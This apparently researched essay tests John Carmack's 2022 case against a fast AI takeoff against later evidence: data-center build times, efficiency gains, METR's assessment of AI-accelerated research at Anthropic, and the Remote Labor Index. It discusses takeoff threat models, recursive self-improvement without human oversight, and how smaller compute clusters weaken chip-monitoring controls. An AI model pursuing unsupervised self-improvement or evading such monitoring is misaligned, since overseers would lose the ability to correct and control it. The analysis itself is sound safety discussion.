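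The commenter also argues that a simple idea need not produce quick results. A 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet getting from that core to today's systems took many years of research. Go and chess programs likewise took years to pass through the range of human skill. The commenter estimates that a program like AlphaZero needs 30 to 300 times more computation to go from a skilled human's level to a strongly superhuman one.

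How long that takes depends on the size of the first machine. If a skilled-human AGI runs on ten H100s, 300 times as much computation means 3,000 H100s, which a large company could provide from chips it already owns. If it fills the largest data center in the world, the expansion would take years of construction. The commenter grants that data centers built for language models might still be "lying around" when the new method arrives. In that case the construction would already be finished, so it wouldn't provide the warning Carmack was counting on.

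Another comment on the essay put the chance of a takeoff like the one Yudkowsky described at about 3%. That meant a small team with fewer than 32 H100s going from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group had built powerful AI. It also predicted that takeoff would take six months to a few years, with some chance of a decade. Carmack would probably not call a few years fast, but a six-month takeoff could be over before anyone finished a new data center.

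## What the evidence since 2022 shows

A company can now build a very large data center in about four months if it rushes. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, says it set up Colossus, a Memphis site with 100,000 GPUs, in 122 days in 2024 and doubled it in another 92. Carmack said in 2022 that even a thousand GPUs were hard to get from a cloud provider. If a clan of 128 AGIs needs 3,000 GPUs, the enlarged Colossus could run more than 8,000 AGIs.

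xAI had some advantages. It moved into an empty factory and brought in gas turbines instead of waiting for the grid. The industry as a whole looks more like Carmack's description. The International Energy Agency expects data centers to double their electricity use by 2030, but it also found that late grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment are holding back growth, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland need far more power than the local grids can supply, so companies won't build all of them.

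Carmack was right that physical shortages limit how fast the world's total computing power can grow, but a single site with enough money does not take "years to build". A takeoff might not need a new site at all. One of Byrnes's critics had worried that large data centers would already exist when a new method arrived, and such data centers have now been built.

### More ability from the same chips

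Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better methods have contributed more than bigger machines to the recent growth in AI's abilities. Anthropic used less than $10^{26}$ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art. backslashN (2026) pointed out in a LessWrong thread, *backslashN's Shortform*, that this total covers every stage of training.

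A GPU rated at $10^{15}$ operations a second might manage 40% of that in practice. At that speed, $10^{26}$ operations would take 32,000 GPUs three months, or the first 100,000 GPUs at Colossus about one month. So Carmack's "thousands of GPUs" was, if anything, a low guess for the number used to train today's best models, but several companies now own that many.

Vladimir Nesov, who writes on LessWrong about AI hardware, replied to backslashN that "most" does not rule out that Anthropic's largest models used more. He guessed that the training methods that became available in 2026 improve results about as much as tripling the computation would. If so, a laboratory that once needed $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations to reach some level could reach it with $10^{26}$, which is still far more than a small team in a basement could perform.

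*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that better methods cut the computation needed to train an AI to a given level about sixfold a year. At that rate, it falls a thousandfold in just under four years. Carmack expected AGI to become a thousand times cheaper over a couple of decades. He was talking about the cost of running it, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But his whole argument depends on the hardware an AGI needs shrinking slowly, and the hardware needed for training, at least, has been shrinking fast.

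Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish expects progress to speed up, even if training runs don't grow much, as AI takes on more of the research into methods, which would be recursive self-improvement.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

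In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). In an interview published on 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes this as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors. This uses the term loosely, because people still direct the work, and so the two statements may not conflict. AI could help with nearly everything and still leave the overall pace about the same if people remain the slowest part.

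The most detailed evidence comes from METR, a group that evaluates AI models and their risks. Its researchers studied Anthropic's data for months and concluded that the company's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR measured progress with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI and found no bottleneck that would clearly stop the speed-up from continuing. But METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the conclusion.

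Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, estimated how much help the researchers must be getting. Her calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) uses a standard formula from economics:

$$S \propto L^{a}\,C^{1-a}$$

Here $S$ is the speed at which methods improve, $L$ is research labor by people or AI, and $C$ is the computing power available for experiments. Cotra sets $a$ at one half, which makes labor and computing power equally important. Larger training runs also produce better models, so doubling overall progress means improving methods two to three times as fast. If $C$ stays the same, that takes four to nine times as much labor. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because the easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally put the gain at about twelvefold.

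The formula also shows how a shortage of chips could hold research back. With $a$ at 0.55, doubling $S$ takes about 3.5 times as much labor if the laboratory's computing power stays the same, but only twice as much if its computing power also doubles. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company with faster researchers has a strong incentive to buy them more chips. After allowing for this, he puts AI's share of the speed-up below one half, compared with METR's 80%. This gives Carmack some support, since even a laboratory full of AI researchers would have to wait for chips to test its ideas.

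Another explanation is that Anthropic caught up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier industry-wide acceleration of 90% to April 2024, about when laboratories began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason before answering. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running LessWrong thread, nostalgebraist points out that this acceleration came almost entirely from OpenAI's models, at a time when AI agents were still too weak to do much research. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. If the same improvement had reached them later, their progress sped up once and needn't speed up again.

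OpenAI's figures show an even sharper change. The company published the pretraining loss of 13 models, measured on its own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before later training turns it into an assistant. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, seven times as fast.

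*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up this stage of training, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, on chips it already had. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened. The explanation involves no AI self-improvement, but it would still weaken Carmack's case, because it would mean that progress can jump within months when better methods are used in existing data centers.

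Tom Davidson, whose takeoff model gives computing power a central role, revised his views after METR's assessment. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he writes that extra labor has already doubled the pace of research despite limits on computing power, which rules out the strongest claims that research can't speed up without more of it. He still thinks a shortage could slow research later. Some methods may also work only in larger models, so researchers with a fixed stock of chips might never discover them. He now expects AI to take over AI research sooner than he had thought, and considers it somewhat more likely than before that an intelligence explosion would follow, though "far from inevitable".

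The sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated is a doubling every 20 weeks, whereas a thousandfold gain in one year would require a doubling every five weeks. If Anthropic started from the estimated rate and now improves its methods two to three times as fast, as Cotra estimates, its training efficiency doubles every seven to ten weeks. This is a rough calculation from two uncertain numbers, and it doesn't show that the pace will keep rising. Still, the software route to a fast takeoff looks much more plausible than it did in 2022.

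### A remote worker before a toddler

The *Remote Labor Index*, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, is a fairly direct test of Carmack's "universal remote worker". It tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often their work is at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%.

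An agent that fails on most projects isn't yet a universal worker. A freelance project also leaves out much of a remote job, such as learning how a company works over several months or noticing that a client has asked for the wrong thing. But the agents' success rate rose from one project in 40 to two in five in 13 months, and at a similar pace the index will soon be too easy to tell the best models apart. Carmack had guessed that AGI might arrive within a decade, a forecast that now looks cautious when applied to paid work done through a computer.

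However, no well-known model passes the toddler test for "signs of life" if it is read strictly, because the test requires human-like learning. Today's models do most of their learning before release, from far more text than any child could hear, and using them does not normally change their weights. They can pick up a task from instructions or keep notes for later, which is a kind of learning. Nesov thinks OpenAI and Anthropic also keep training existing models on more data and release the results as new versions. If he is right, the laboratory still decides what the model learns next, so the model doesn't learn from its own experience as a toddler does.

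AI has therefore learned to do much of an adult's work without passing through the toddler stage. Carmack's predicted date for signs of life is more than three years away, so that prediction could still prove right. He also expected AI to advance along a smooth spectrum from animal to human abilities, which would provide early warning. Both of those expectations have held up less well.

### What Carmack has done since

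Carmack has kept working toward a toddler-level AI. Early in 2023 he told Dallas Innovates that companies raising billions for AI would be tempted to take the first profitable "off-ramp", which would distract them from the distant goal. He himself promised "zero near-term business opportunities", in a passage that Thurrott's *John Carmack interview about AGI* reprinted. He thought the mainstream approach might create a great deal of value without leading to AGI. He had been more optimistic about that approach in an interview before the podcast, when he told Kushner, in *Masters of Disruption*, that it would "almost certainly" work with enough time and resources, but that there might be a shortcut.

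The shortcut Carmack is looking for is hard to reconcile with his case against a fast takeoff. He told Kushner that he wanted a "clever hack" that might need only 1% of the resources, and that the choice of approach could make a 100-fold or 1,000-fold difference. At a fireside chat about Keen, he said the computing power required was "probably not that large in the larger scheme of things". He reasoned that a child's first year amounts to about a billion frames of video at 30 frames a second, which he said would fit on a thumb drive. (A one-terabyte drive would have room for about a kilobyte per frame.) Since a one-year-old is plainly intelligent, he argued, the right algorithm shouldn't need all the data on the internet.

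If the hack worked, a machine of 3,000 GPUs would need only 30. Carmack might answer that the first AGI would be inefficient and that the hack would be found later. But he was looking for it so that he could build AGI first. His hope that Keen will succeed on a small budget is hard to reconcile with his expectation that the size of the machine will slow everyone down.

In September 2023 Carmack teamed up with Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards, and chief scientific advisor at the Canadian institute Amii. Amii's *John Carmack & Rich Sutton Partner to Accelerate AGI Development* (2023) gives their aim as a genuine AI prototype by 2030, including signs of life. Sutton wanted to build long-lived agents that learn to predict and control what they sense. A year earlier, Carmack's first argument against a fast takeoff had been the shortage of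 GPUs. He now said the field was "awash in capital, compute, and data" but still followed fashions that might hold back important breakthroughs.

By 2025 Carmack's research had moved to physical hardware. Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025) describes a robot that plays a real Atari console, watching the screen through a camera and moving the joystick. Carmack argued that researchers had become too comfortable with "turn-based" simulations, in which the game pauses while the program decides what to do. A real console keeps running during that time, and the camera and mechanical joystick add errors and delays.

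In 2022 Carmack called training at the pace of physical objects "an enormous handicap". He always wanted an AGI to run in real time, so the robot isn't a complete reversal, but he now seems to think that simulations leave out something important. This also weakens his idea that a toddler-level AI could be schooled quickly. Engineers can copy a program and run a thousand simulated lessons at once, but running a thousand lessons on real consoles takes either a thousand robots or much more time. A slower education would make a sudden takeoff by this route less likely, which supports his conclusion in a way he hadn't intended.

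Sutton left Keen in July 2026 to found a startup called Oak Lab with his collaborator Khurram Javed. He praised Carmack and described the new company as following "a slightly different path" (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). Sutton considers current deep learning weak and inefficient. He wants to build an agent that never stops learning and needs no more power than a human brain, which uses about 20 watts, while a single data-center GPU uses hundreds. If he succeeds, many people will already own enough hardware for an AGI, as Byrnes feared, and the need for data centers that Carmack described won't delay anyone.

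### Time to prepare

More than four years have passed since the interview, and so far no AI has taken over. Carmack was right that there would be time for debate. It is harder to say whether anyone has used that time to learn how to make a much more capable system safe.

Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models to be low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and only to a lesser degree because of safeguards or alignment training. In its October 2026 review, METR called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Safety that depends on limited abilities will not last as those abilities grow, and METR found a month later that Anthropic's models were improving twice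 as fast as before.

If today's models don't pass the toddler test, then by Carmack's rule it is still too early for serious discussion of safety, even though AI can already do two in five freelance projects and a large share of AI research. The laboratories haven't waited. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that each company adopt limits based on pretraining loss and other measures, and not cross them until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea and wrote that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. He also pointed out that pretraining loss misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning after pretraining.

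Carmack's other safeguard was that everyone would see the data centers going up. backslashN worries that seeing them no longer helps much, because plans for international control of AI depend on watching large clusters of chips, and better methods let smaller clusters do dangerous work. Anthropic now wants regulation to cover large developers' models trained with at least $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of the threshold it earlier supported as a starting point. A training run of that size would take about 3,200 GPUs three months. That is roughly the size of the machine Carmack had in mind for the first AGI and less than a sixtieth of the enlarged Colossus, so a company could train such a model in a small part of a data center that everyone already knew about.
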